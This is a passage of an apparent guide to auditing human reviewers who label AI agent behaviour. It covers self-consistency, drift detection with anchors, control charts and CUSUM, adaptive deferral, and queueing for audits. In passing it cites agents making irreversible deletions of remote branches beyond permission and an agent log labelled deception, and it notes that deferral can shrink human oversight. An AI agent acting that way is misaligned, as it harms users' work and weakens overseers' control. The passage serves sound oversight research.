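If the gap is short, reviewers may remember their answer and repeat it without judging the case again. Let s be the share of labels a reviewer would repeat after judging every case afresh, and m the share of repeats they answer from memory. Then

observed agreement = m + (1 − m)s

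If s is 82% and the reviewer remembers half the cases, observed agreement is 91%.

After a long gap, memory matters less, but the reviewer may have changed their view of some cases. If v is the share of yes-or-no cases on which their view has reversed, then

observed agreement = (1 − v)s + v(1 − s)

With s still 82% and v at 10%, agreement is 76%. The same hypothetical person could score 91% after an hour and 76% after a year while reading just as carefully each time. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing the time between the two reviews.

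In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions. Three days later, they repeated 75 of the comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). People's values have little time to change in three days, so many of the reversals probably came from weak preferences. People repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, and the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. But with so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference between those two rates runs from −7 to 37 percentage points, even before allowing for there being only ten people.

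An organisation should be better able to distinguish memory, inconsistency and changed views if it randomly assigns repeats to different gaps, such as one week, one month and six months, because no single gap separates them. If agreement falls between one week and one month and then levels off, fading memory is a likely reason. A further fall by six months would suggest that views or rules have changed.

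### Two annotators and 80 repeated labels

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) studies the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as "annoying", "legitimate", "unsure" or "garbled", without knowing which papers the uses came from. They worried that reading so many examples would make the phrase more annoying, and one of them felt that it did.

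The annotators worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 examples from early on came back later under new identifiers. These are the results for the 80 repeats:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same label both times | 61 (76%) | 67 (84%) |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Other changes | 12 | 11 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 1 | 0.5 |

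The 95% intervals for the two annotators' consistency overlap (66% to 84% and 74% to 90%), so the second annotator may not be more consistent than the first. Most of the changed answers switched between "legitimate" and "unsure".

McNemar's test can show whether one reviewer is stricter than another, and also whether one person's changes run mainly in one direction. For the second use, it counts only the repeats where the label changed to or from "annoying". If there is no direction, each of these changes is equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

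The second annotator made two changes into the category and none out of it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would go the same way with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5, which is the p-value. The first annotator's seven changes split three and four, which is as even as possible, so the p-value is 1.

Neither result proves that the annotators were stable. If all n changes go the same way, the p-value is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is below the usual limit of 0.05 only when n is at least six. Two changes therefore could not have produced a significant result. The first annotator's seven changes could have, but only if all of them went the same way. If each of those changes had an 80% chance of being towards "annoying", all seven would go that way only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). An 80% chance of detecting such a tendency requires about 20 changes, or about 230 repeats at this annotator's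 rate.

A high p-value doesn't show that someone is consistent, either. A reviewer who changed 20 labels to "harmful" and 20 to "safe" in 80 repeats would also have a p-value of 1, despite contradicting half of their earlier answers.

The repeats also couldn't have detected a change in labelling between the two days, because every example was repeated within its own batch. The second annotator called 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. That rise may be chance, since a test of the trend over this annotator's whole labelling order gave a p-value of 0.07. To check whether the labelling had changed, the researchers would have had to repeat some examples from the first batch in the second.

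### How self-inconsistency limits agreement

If two reviewers share the same views on a yes-or-no question but each records the wrong answer in a random 10% of cases, they will agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). For the same reason, a reviewer who reads each case twice will give the same answer both times in only 82% of cases. Discussing values would not raise the reviewers' agreement to 90%, because they already share the same views. They would have to cut their error rate to about 5%.

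The limit also holds when there is no right answer. For a given case, let p be the probability that the first reviewer answers "harmful" on any occasion, and q the same probability for the second. If their readings are independent, then

first reviewer's agreement with themselves = p² + (1 − p)²

second reviewer's agreement with themselves = q² + (1 − q)²

agreement with each other = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

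The average of the first two lines exceeds the third by (p − q)², which can't be negative. Over many cases, two people therefore can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves, apart from chance variation in the sample. The gap between the average self-agreement rate and the rate at which they agree with each other measures how much their tendencies differ.

This allows a rough estimate for the "rather than" study. When all labels other than "annoying" are merged into one, the first annotator repeated 73 of 80 labels and the second 78 of 80, an average of 94.4%. They disagreed with each other on 12.0% of the examples, and nearly half of that disagreement would have arisen even if their tastes had been identical. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects differences between the annotators more than inconsistency within each. There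 are too few repeats to establish the proportions, and if the annotators remembered some examples, inconsistency accounts for more of the disagreement than this estimate suggests.

### A reader who kept the boundaries and changed the names

A label can have several parts, and some may be more consistent than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". Shvets did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Models from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families did the same task ten times each, in fresh sessions.

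Shvets usually put the boundaries in similar places but often changed the function. The table gives kappa between Shvets's own readings, and the range of the gap between boundaries and functions for the AI models:

| Myth | Boundaries | Functions | Shvets's gap | AI models' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.731 | 0.291 | 0.440 | −0.178 to 0.084 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.655 | 0.203 | 0.452 | 0.032 to 0.160 |
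| Gudea | 0.465 | 0.168 | 0.298 | 0.065 to 0.291 |

In two of the myths, the start of a function also shifted one stretch of text earlier or later between readings roughly twice as often as chance would produce. Shvets designed the test for this pattern after noticing it, so it needs confirmation on new data.

Shvets proposes using these patterns to check whether supposedly human labels came from a machine. Labels that are as stable as their boundaries would suggest a model's work. The evidence is too limited for that use. It comes from one person, who also designed the scheme, and from only three texts, so it can't show how other people would behave. On Gudea, Gemini's gap was 0.291 and Shvets's was 0.298, so a cut-off that separated the human from every model on every myth would have to fall between those two numbers.

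The gap may also depend on timing. The models repeated the task almost immediately, while Shvets waited weeks or months. Shvets argues that timing can't explain the gap because the boundaries and functions come from the same readings, but this assumes that time affects both equally. A change of scene could prompt a reader to divide the text in the same place again, while the reader has to choose the word "negotiation" without such a cue. Shvets suggests repeating the task after a short interval, which would help test whether timing matters.

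Shvets and the models worked from the function names alone, so a careful person with written definitions might name the functions consistently and be mistaken for a machine. Someone who used a different AI model each time might pass as human. An organisation shouldn't accuse a reviewer based on this pattern, but it can still use the method of scoring the parts of a label separately. For example, a reviewer might mark the same step in an agent's log as the start of the trouble in both March and June, but call it "deception" in March and "mistake" in June.

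### Why an answer might change

A mismatch between a reviewer's two answers to the same case does not show which answer is right. Suppose a reviewer errs randomly on 10% of yes-or-no cases where a policy determines the correct answer. When their two answers match, they are right 0.81/0.82 = 99% of the time. When the answers differ, each is equally likely to be correct, so replacing the old label with the new one would not make the label more likely to be correct, and the case needs another reading.

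The record can help explain why a reviewer's answer changed. An answer given two seconds after a long case opened suggests a slip. If the instructions changed between the readings, the reviewer may have followed both versions correctly. If the second screen included a log missing from the first, the reviewer was judging different evidence each time.

Reviewers also learn as they work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* had people label the same texts before and after the main phase of their work to see how the experience affected them. Low agreement between the two sets of labels could be a sign of progress. To check whether it is, an organisation needs cases whose answers it has already settled, because a reviewer can become more confident and more consistent without becoming more accurate.

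Some people have only a slight preference, or none. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an annotator who would choose answer A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference. That annotator would make the same choice twice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, even without making a mistake. An "unsure" option lets reviewers record their doubt, but the "rather than" study shows that people may then waver between "unsure" and a definite answer.

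A reviewer may also have changed their mind. Someone who used to accept a broad reading of "clean up old branches" might now think irreversible deletions need an explicit instruction. If so, their answers to similar cases should have shifted in the same direction at about the same time. The organisation then has to decide which standard it wants, and whether to relabel old cases it still uses for training.

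### Hearing the reviewer and limiting the history

Reviewers should have a chance to explain a mismatch before anyone treats it as a fault. Ideally, they first answer the case again without seeing either old label. They can then look at both earlier screens and both versions of the instructions, and add an explanation to the record. "Both answers are defensible" should be an acceptable reply.

Wu's experiment is a reason to be cautious about explanations given long afterwards, because people can sincerely justify a choice they never made. But many explanations include something the organisation can check. If a reviewer remembers that the conversation was missing in March, the stored screen will show whether it was. This also protects the reviewer, since a manager can't claim that the evidence was plainly visible when it wasn't.

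A reviewer's consistency can't be estimated precisely from a few repeated items. If a reviewer gives the same label on 18 of 20 repeated items, the 95% interval for their consistency runs from 70% to 97%. Suppose a company tests 50 reviewers on 20 repeated items each, and every reviewer has an 82% chance of giving the same label on any item. Ranking them by score would reward or penalize them for chance differences, since on average two or three would match 13 or fewer of their earlier labels and about five would match 19 or 20.

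*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that rates annotators by a weighted mix of their agreement with themselves and with others. Like the Dawid–Skene model, this combined score can penalise a minority view. With equal weights, a hypothetical reviewer with a defensible minority view who agrees with themselves 95% of the time and with colleagues 60% of the time would score 77.5%. A less consistent colleague, who agrees with themselves 82% of the time and with others 80% of the time, would score 81%.

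Years of a reviewer's labels about harmful content may reveal their political or religious views, and the timestamps show when they took breaks or slowed down, perhaps because of illness. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have inaccuracies corrected. Wherever it operates, an organisation should state in advance who may see a reviewer's history, what they may use it for and how long the organisation will keep it linked to the reviewer's name.

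The labels can be kept for longer than the link between them and the reviewer's name. For most audits, analysts need to know only that two answers came from the same person, so they can work with codes while someone outside the reviewer's line of management holds the list of names. Codes offer weak protection in a team of five, where colleagues may recognise each other's shifts or opinions. Access to the stored cases also needs to be restricted, because they may contain users' private conversations.

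Keeping no history would also have a drawback, since a record of declining accuracy could justify shorter sessions. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

Mou and colleagues use a person's recent results to decide whether that person or a model should handle the next case. Their system can check the person's answers only on cases it sends them, and otherwise carries forward the last known result. A reviewer who makes a mistake just before the cases stop coming could therefore still look unreliable after a rest. An organisation that assigns work this way should keep sending everyone some cases, so that reviewers can show they have recovered.

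## Detecting drift in labels over time

Drift is a lasting change over time in how a reviewer or group labels comparable cases. Suppose a review desk labelled 8% of its cases "harmful" in March and 6% in June. The AI agents may have become safer, or the reviewers may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. If the reviewers became more lenient, a monitor trained on the June labels would learn to ignore behaviour that reviewers would have stopped in March.

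### Four reasons for a changed rate

The rate of harmful labels may change because the cases have changed. Suppose that 10% of the cases in March were deletions on remote servers, and that reviewers labeled 60% of those deletions and 2% of all other cases as harmful, for an overall rate of 7.8%. If deletions make up only 6% of cases in June, the rate falls to 5.5%, even though reviewers treat each kind of case exactly as before. A new filter that removes some flagged cases before reviewers see them can have the same effect.

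The desk may also have changed its instructions or its staff. A new rule that deletions need explicit permission will immediately raise the rate of "harmful" labels, and a few lenient new reviewers will lower it. The fourth possibility is drift in the strict sense, where the same people, under the same instructions, start to judge the same kind of case differently.

A change in agents' behaviour can change how reviewers label it. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer, including things they had previously left out. If agents became safer, reviewers might therefore start to call milder behaviour harmful, and the rate of harmful labels would hide the improvement. But inspectors also tend to miss rare faults, which can have the opposite effect, so a manager can't assume which way the labels will drift.

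AI labellers need the same checks. Changing the prompt or model is like changing the instructions or staff in a human labelling team, and either change can have a large effect. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that prompt wording and model choice could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points on tasks typical of business research.

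### New labels for old cases

To separate a change in the cases from a change in the labelling, the desk can draw a random sample of March's cases and mix them, unmarked, into June's queue. These are invented results:

| Cases | When reviewers labelled them | Labelled "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 8% |
| March | June | 5% |
| June | June | 6% |

June's reviewers find June's cases slightly worse than March's (6% against 5%), so the agents have not become safer. Labelling has become three points more lenient, which more than hides the one-point rise between the two sets of cases. Detecting this shift in labelling requires a large sample. If 7% of the old cases get a different label the second time, the 95% margin of error for the three-point fall is about 1.6 points with 1,000 cases and about five points with 100.

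Random assignment then helps show how much of those three points came from changes in instructions, staff and judgment. When the desk introduces new instructions, a randomly chosen half of the reviewers can switch two weeks before the others, while both halves receive cases at random. Any new gap between the halves comes from the instructions. Random assignment also makes newcomers and experienced reviewers comparable, because they see the same mix of cases in the same week. When newcomers get the easy cases, as they do at many desks, a low "harmful" rate among them is weak evidence of how strict they are.

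The desk can check whether individuals have changed by giving experienced reviewers hidden repeats of their own cases from March, with the original instructions and context. Labels that change mostly from "harmful" to "safe" would suggest a more lenient standard. This test works best if the instructions have stayed the same, because reviewers can't fully forget a newer rule.

The study of the phrase "rather than" had no planned test for drift, so it offers only indirect evidence. The second annotator labelled a larger share of uses "annoying" in the second batch than in the first, possibly by chance, but the share was flat within each batch. The first annotator labelled the same examples and found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second, which is weak evidence against a change in the examples. But the two annotators seldom agreed on which uses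 were annoying, so the second batch could still have contained more uses that annoyed the second annotator.

Zamaraeva and colleagues limited the effect of drift by showing annotators old and new papers in random order. A change in an annotator's mood then affects both groups about equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone. A review desk that compares two versions of an agent should likewise mix their cases. If reviewers finish all the cases from one version before they start on the next, drift will look like a difference between the versions.

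### Anchor items

Relabelling old cases can explain a change after somebody has noticed it. To monitor labels continuously, a desk can reuse anchor items, which are cases with a fixed reference label. If reviewers' answers to the same anchors change, new cases can't be the reason.

Anchors should cover the range of ordinary work, including borderline cases, because reviewers can become more lenient without changing their answers to obvious ones. Reviewers should also see them at random times, so that one slow afternoon isn't mistaken for a lasting trend.

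The desk should count matches separately for harmful and safe anchors. Suppose it uses 25 of each and reviewers match the reference on 90% of each. If they become more lenient, they might match on 80% of the harmful anchors and 98% of the safe ones. Overall agreement would drop only from 90% to 89%, while the share of anchors they call harmful would fall from 50% to 41%.

### A weekly control chart

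Some mismatches occur every week by chance, so the desk needs a rule for when a bad week deserves attention. Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, developed the control chart for factories in the 1920s. It plots a measurement over time with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross, usually three standard errors (three "sigma") from the baseline. For a proportion p based on n items, the lower limit is

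p − 3√[p(1 − p)/n]

In an invented example, a desk checks 50 anchors a week and reviewers normally match the reference on 90% of them. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 4.2 percentage points. The lower limit, three standard errors below 90%, is about 77.3%, or 38.6 matches, so the chart gives an alarm at 38 matches or fewer. The upper limit would be above 100%, so this chart can't detect an improvement.

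If the true match rate falls to 82%, the expected count is 41 matches a week, which is still above the limit. The chart gives an alarm in only 18% of such weeks and takes 5.7 weeks on average to detect the fall, even though mismatches have nearly doubled from five a week to nine.

In return, the chart gives a false alarm only about once every 311 weeks, or six years, when reviewers are steady. This is based on the exact probabilities for 50 yes-or-no results. Standard tables would be too optimistic because they assume a symmetrical bell curve, and when reviewers usually match, unusually bad weeks are more common than the curve predicts. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, for example, gives one false alarm in 370 points for a chart with limits on both sides, which implies one in 741 for a lower limit alone.

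The baseline also has to be accurate. Ten weeks at 50 anchors a week would estimate it to within about 2.6 percentage points. If the true rate were 88% and the desk had set its limit for 90%, false alarms would come every 74 weeks.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A weekly chart checks each week separately, so it doesn't flag four mediocre weeks in a row if none of them crosses the limit. The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the shortfalls from week to week. According to JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, the method suits detecting small shifts and gradual drift.

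The desk first picks an allowance, the number of mismatches it will tolerate each week without adding to the sum. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, puts the best allowance halfway between normal performance and the fall the chart should detect. The invented desk expects five mismatches in a normal week and nine after a fall to 82%, so its allowance is seven. Each week it calculates

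new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + mismatches − 7)

A good week lowers the sum, but never below zero, so a run of good weeks can't hide a later decline. The desk investigates when the sum reaches a limit, here 6. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same calculation in standard errors, with a second sum for changes in the other direction.

| Week | Matches out of 50 | Mismatches | Sum |
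|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 43 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 39 | 11 | 8 |

In the last four weeks of this invented example, reviewers matched on 82% of anchors. The weekly chart gave no alarm because no week had as few as 38 matches, but the cumulative sum passed its limit in week 6. That sum was last at zero in week 2, which suggests that the desk should recheck labels from week 3 onward.

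A lower limit detects drift sooner but gives more false alarms. These are the average times for the invented desk:

| Rule | One false alarm every | Notices a fall to 86% after | Notices a fall to 82% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly chart | 311 weeks | 25 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | 299 weeks | 12 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 68 weeks | 7 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

With a limit of 6, CUSUM has nearly the same rate of false alarms as the weekly chart and detects the smaller fall in half the time. A limit of 4 is faster still but gives a false alarm every 16 months, which may be acceptable for one chart. A manager who kept such a chart for each of ten reviewers would get a false alarm about every seven weeks, so an alarm should lead to a check of the anchors and recent cases before anybody questions a reviewer.

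After retraining its reviewers, a desk can find out sooner whether the problem persists by starting the cumulative sum at half the alarm limit. SigmaXL calculates that, on one standard chart, this head start cuts the average time to notice a shift of one standard error from 10.4 points to 6.4, while false alarms rise only from one in 465 points to one in 430. JMP likewise describes the head start as having little effect when nothing is wrong.

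### When anchors wear out

Reviewers will eventually recognise anchors. If they remember the expected answer to a share r of them and match the reference on a share q of the rest, then

observed match rate = r + (1 − r)q

Suppose q falls from 90% to 82%. If reviewers have come to recognise 44% of the anchors by then, the observed rate is still 90%, and the drift will not show on either chart. Reviewers learn to recognise anchors faster when they discuss memorable cases with each other. They can also recognise an anchor by its age, for example if it shows a tool that agents no longer use.

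A desk that uses 50 anchors a week and doesn't want to repeat any within six months needs 1,300 anchors. It should prepare the whole pool at the start, divide it at random into sets, and keep some sets unused. The sets will then be equally difficult on average, so if reviewers match the reference more often on used anchors than on fresh ones in the same week, they probably recognize the used ones. Anchors written later can't be used for this comparison because they may be harder or easier.

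### When the reference label is the problem

For a subjective question, the reference label is also a judgment. A panel might have ruled in January that an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers branches on a remote server. By June, after several users have lost work, the reviewers may all think that deleting remote branches needs explicit permission. Their labels would then differ from the reference, perhaps for good reasons.

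A few outdated reference labels can look like drift. If the references for four of the 50 anchors are out of date and reviewers now give the other answer to those four 90% of the time, the match rate falls from 90% to about 84%. The desk should therefore check which anchors caused an alarm. Many mismatches on a few related anchors suggest a disputed rule, while mismatches spread across unrelated, easy anchors are more likely to come from carelessness.

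A panel can then judge the disputed anchors again, without seeing the old reference or the reviewers' recent answers. If it upholds the old label, the reviewers have moved away from the organisation's standard. If it chooses a different label, the organisation should date the change, keep the old label on record and restart the chart with a new baseline. The panel must not revise references merely because reviewers disagree with them, or the anchors would follow the drift they are supposed to detect. Panel members can drift too, so it helps to include some who don't review cases every day.

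Some anchors have no single defensible answer. If six of ten panel members called a case harmful, the desk can expect about 60% of similar reviewers to do the same, and a drop to 30% would suggest drift.

### Change within a session

Changes that last only an hour don't show up in weekly totals. The best recent evidence on individual sessions comes from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck". Mou and colleagues compared each person's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 people, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks.

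Nine workers passed, about one in 290. If everyone had been right 95% of the time throughout, chance would have produced about one such fall in accuracy. Less accurate workers vary more, so a few of the nine falls may also be due to chance. Harder pictures were not the cause, because other people stayed accurate on the same pictures.

Comparing two halves can also miss how accuracy rises and falls within a session. One worker who passed nine of the ten attention checks fell to about 15% accuracy around the 100th to 120th pictures, then recovered completely. Another improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Both would have good averages for the day despite a run of bad labels partway through.

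### Time of day

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly calls healthy, was 82.74% from 8 to 10 a.m. and 71.70% from 10 a.m. to noon. Each radiologist was assessed only once, so these figures compare different people and do not show whether individual readers got worse during the morning.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020) reports that the radiologists were attending workshops at annual conferences from 2013 to 2017, and that each read 60 cases, 20 of them abnormal. That is a far higher share of cancers than in ordinary screening. With 40 healthy cases each, the gap amounts to about four extra false alarms per reader. Reading times were not randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for experience and specialist training, but early risers may differ from others in unmeasured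 ways.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the sessions lasted only two hours and specificity recovered to 81.39% from 2 to 4 p.m. before falling to 73.95% later in the afternoon. The researchers suggest that late-morning readers needed less evidence to call a case suspicious. Those readers found a slightly higher share of cancers, which fits a lower threshold, but the difference was well within chance. Late-afternoon readers did slightly worse on both measures, which a change of threshold alone wouldn't explain.

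Studies of everyday practice are more relevant to a review desk, and their results are mixed. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review article, reports that among ten trainee radiologists on long shifts, 2% of reports from the last two hours contained a major discrepancy, compared with 1% of earlier reports. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, analysed 35,004 readings by 26 radiologists and found that suspicion scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose by 0.005 points an hour, or 0.05 points over a ten-hour day. Neither result separates changes in the reader from differences between cases, because hospitals may schedule different patients at different hours. A review desk can avoid this problem by releasing cases and anchors in random order throughout the day.

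### Sending fewer cases to a reviewer who is slipping

Basic learning to defer compares the model's chance of being right with the person's. Mou and colleagues let the person's chance change during a session. Their main version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the new case and whether the person was right the last time the system could check. It learns from past sessions whether to rely on the person or let the model answer.

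They tested it on CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that CIFAR-10H is based on, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real workers over 50 steps:

| Worker | Ordinary deferral | Deferral that adapts | Adapts, but never learns whether the person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| Temporary lapse | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
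| Gradual changes | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

The gains range from about 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest is for a worker who failed the attention checks, and many organisations would already have removed that worker.

Withholding all feedback lowered the system's performance by at most 0.36 points, because the system had mostly learned when workers get worse. It had seen many simulated sessions in which a given worker got worse after step 30, so it could send that worker fewer pictures after that step without checking any answers. A simpler version with a separate setting for each step did about equally well.

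Feedback helped more when the simulated worker departed from the timetable. It improved results by between 0.20 and 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy. A learned timetable can also make results worse. When the researchers extended the sessions by ten steps and made the third worker ten points less accurate than before, the recurrent version did 1.58 points worse than ordinary deferral.

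The simulated workers' chance of answering correctly depended only on the step, not on how hard the picture was. Mou and colleagues therefore also replayed the three workers' real answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. But they had drawn each worker's accuracy curve from those same 200 answers, so the replay tests whether the simulation was realistic for a session whose accuracy curve the system already had. It can't show that the same person's accuracy would drop at the same point on another day.

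Two further tests used simulated people who were even less realistic. For chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated a radiologist's weekly pattern taken from a study of fatigue. For hateful posts, they invented three accuracy curves, and the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points. No test involved a real person working with the system.

### When nobody knows whether the reviewer was right

A system that seldom consults a person can send occasional test cases to check whether that person's accuracy has recovered, as Mou and colleagues suggest, but this can take much longer than the lapse itself. Suppose a reviewer's accuracy falls to 60% for a few hours and then recovers to 90%, and the system sends one test case a day. After ten days, a rule that requires at least nine correct answers out of ten would recognise the recovery 74% of the time, and would wrongly clear a reviewer who was still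 at 60% about 5% of the time.

The feedback also comes from an unusual set of cases. If a system sends people only the cases that are difficult for its model, they will make more mistakes than on ordinary work, and an increase in difficulty could look like a decline in their reliability. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because difficulty had no effect on the simulated workers.

Late feedback is another weakness. For the worker with the sharp decline, receiving results only every ten steps cut the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing a random 30% of the results cut it only to 0.27. In the oversight of agents, establishing whether a reviewer was right may take weeks or may never happen.

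When labels are subjective, somebody has to decide what counts as correct before reviewers can be scored. If the system scores reviewers by their agreement with the majority, it will send fewer cases to anyone with a consistent minority view, and it will miss any drift that the whole group shares. If it scores them against the model's own answers, it will favour reviewers who repeat the model's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that when the system rates a person as unreliable and the model takes over more cases, human oversight shrinks even if the model is wrong.

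Anchors that a settled policy covers would give a fairer score, but there are too few of them to track a reviewer from hour to hour. With ten anchors a day, a reviewer who normally matches 90% of them would match seven or fewer about one day in 14 by chance. A desk could still combine results from many days to decide how long sessions should be or when to schedule breaks, without judging how any one person did on a particular afternoon.

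## Fitting the audit into the time reviewers have

Second readings, hidden repeats, anchors and seeded cases all take time that reviewers could spend on new flags. The hypothetical desk of five reviewers can review 30 flags an hour and receives 24. If a second person also reads one flag in eight, the load rises to 27 readings an hour and the mean wait nearly triples, from 5.5 minutes to about 15.

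### Letting second readings wait

Most of that delay is avoidable, because a second reading of a closed case is rarely urgent. The desk can put second readings in a separate queue that reviewers work from only when no new flag is waiting. A reviewer who has started a second reading finishes it before taking a new flag.

The American researcher Alan Cobham worked out mean waits for queues of this kind in 1954. Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of teaching notes from the Israeli university, gives the formula for several equally fast servers. Let P be the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy, which Erlang C puts at 0.76 for 27 readings an hour. New flags take up a share ρ₁ = 24/30 = 0.8 of the desk's capacity, and second readings a share ρ₂ = 3/30 = 0.1. Then

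mean wait of a new flag = P ÷ [30(1 − ρ₁)]

mean wait of a second reading = P ÷ [30(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

The results are 0.127 hours, or 7.6 minutes, for a new flag and 1.27 hours, or 76 minutes, for a second reading.

The formula comes from adding up the parts of a flag's wait. When all five reviewers are busy, one of them finishes every two minutes on average. A flag that arrives then has to wait for the flags ahead of it to be taken, and then for one more reviewer to finish. If the mean wait for such flags is w₁ minutes, the flags ahead account for 0.8w₁ of it, by Little's law, and the last reviewer adds two minutes on average. So w₁ = 2 + 0.8w₁, which gives ten minutes.

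When a second reading has to wait, it also waits for one reviewer to finish (two minutes) and for the queued flags to clear (eight minutes). Second readings already in the queue add 0.1w₂, and new flags that arrive while it waits and go ahead of it add 0.8w₂. So w₂ = 10 + 0.9w₂, which gives w₂ = 100 minutes. Because 24% of cases find a free reviewer and don't wait, the overall mean waits are 76% of these figures.

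Giving new flags priority also shortens their longest waits. *Explicit Results for the Distributions of Queue Lengths* (Zuk and Kirszenblat, 2023) gives the distribution of the number of urgent cases waiting when everyone is busy. It implies that 5% of new flags would wait more than 27 minutes, compared with 54 minutes if both kinds of reading shared one queue.

New flags still wait two minutes longer than they would without an audit, because some arrive during a second reading. If reviewers paused second readings whenever a new flag needed a reviewer, flags would again wait 5.5 minutes and second readings would wait about 93 minutes. That calculation assumes reviewers can resume a half-read case exactly where they stopped, which is optimistic for a long agent log.

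Giving some readings priority shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for others, so the average over all 27 readings an hour is still 15 minutes. The Technion notes show that if all readings take equally long on average, waiting does the least total harm when the cases harmed most by each minute of delay go first. A reading for an agent that is still running therefore comes before an audit of last week's labels. But if the desk needs a second opinion before it ends a training run, that reading belongs in the urgent queue.

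Like Erlang C, the formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that reading times are exponentially distributed, and that reviewers take the oldest case first, though here that order applies within each queue. It also assumes that second readings take as long on average as first ones, and that any reviewer can take any case, even though the person who gave the first answer can't give the second.

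On a day with 27 new flags an hour, a second reading of one in eight would bring the load to 30.4 an hour, more than the desk can handle. Second readings would pile up, and new flags would wait about 20 minutes instead of 15. If a manager cancelled the audit on busy days, the desk would never learn how accurate its reviewers are when they are most likely to hurry. The desk should still pick that day's audit cases at random and read them later in the week. If the list becomes too long, it can drop cases at random, with every day equally likely to lose cases.

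### What each reading can answer

In a 40-hour week, the desk receives 960 flags, and one extra reading for every eight flags gives it 120 readings to spend on auditing. This is one possible split for the invented desk:

| Reading | Question it answers | Number a week | What 13 weeks can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading of a flagged case | Do reviewers agree about flags? | 30 | Agreement of 90%, give or take 3 points |
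| Unflagged case | What does the monitor miss? | 20 | A miss rate below about 1.2%, if all 260 cases are harmless |
| Hidden repeat | Do reviewers repeat their own answers? | 10 | Consistency of 82%, give or take 7 points |
| Anchor | Has the standard moved? | 50 | Drift, through a weekly chart |
| Seeded case | Do reviewers catch known faults? | 10 | A catch rate of 80%, give or take 7 points |

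The margins of error are calculated as if the readings were independent, so the true margins are somewhat wider. The results for repeats and seeded cases describe the reviewers as a group, because 130 readings come to only 26 per reviewer, too few to assess each one individually.

Second readings can also show how many flags were right, provided someone with authority over the policy settles disagreements, but they won't reveal mistakes that both readers make. Anchors take the largest share because the weekly chart needs about 50 results to show a moderate change. Reviewers who are more concerned about what their monitor misses could use 25 anchors, accept slower alarms, and read more than twice as many unflagged cases.

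Hidden repeats, anchors and seeded cases can't all go to the back of the queue, because reviewers would then see them only in quiet moments, might learn to recognise them, and would probably do better on them than they would on a busy afternoon. If the 70 disguised cases a week join the urgent queue at random times and only the other 50 readings wait, new flags wait 10.8 minutes on average and the low-priority readings about 108. Testing reviewers under live conditions therefore adds about five minutes to the average wait for a new flag, whereas an audit consisting only of second readings adds two.

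### Giving each sampled case its proper weight

To estimate the total number of bad cases, the desk has to combine samples from groups of very different sizes. In a hypothetical week, a monitor flags 1,000 cases and leaves 100,000 unflagged. Auditors read a random 500 from each group and find 100 bad cases in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample.

Each audited flagged case stands for two cases, and each audited unflagged case for 200. The estimates are

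flagged: 100 × 2 = 200 bad cases

unflagged: 1 × 200 = 200 bad cases

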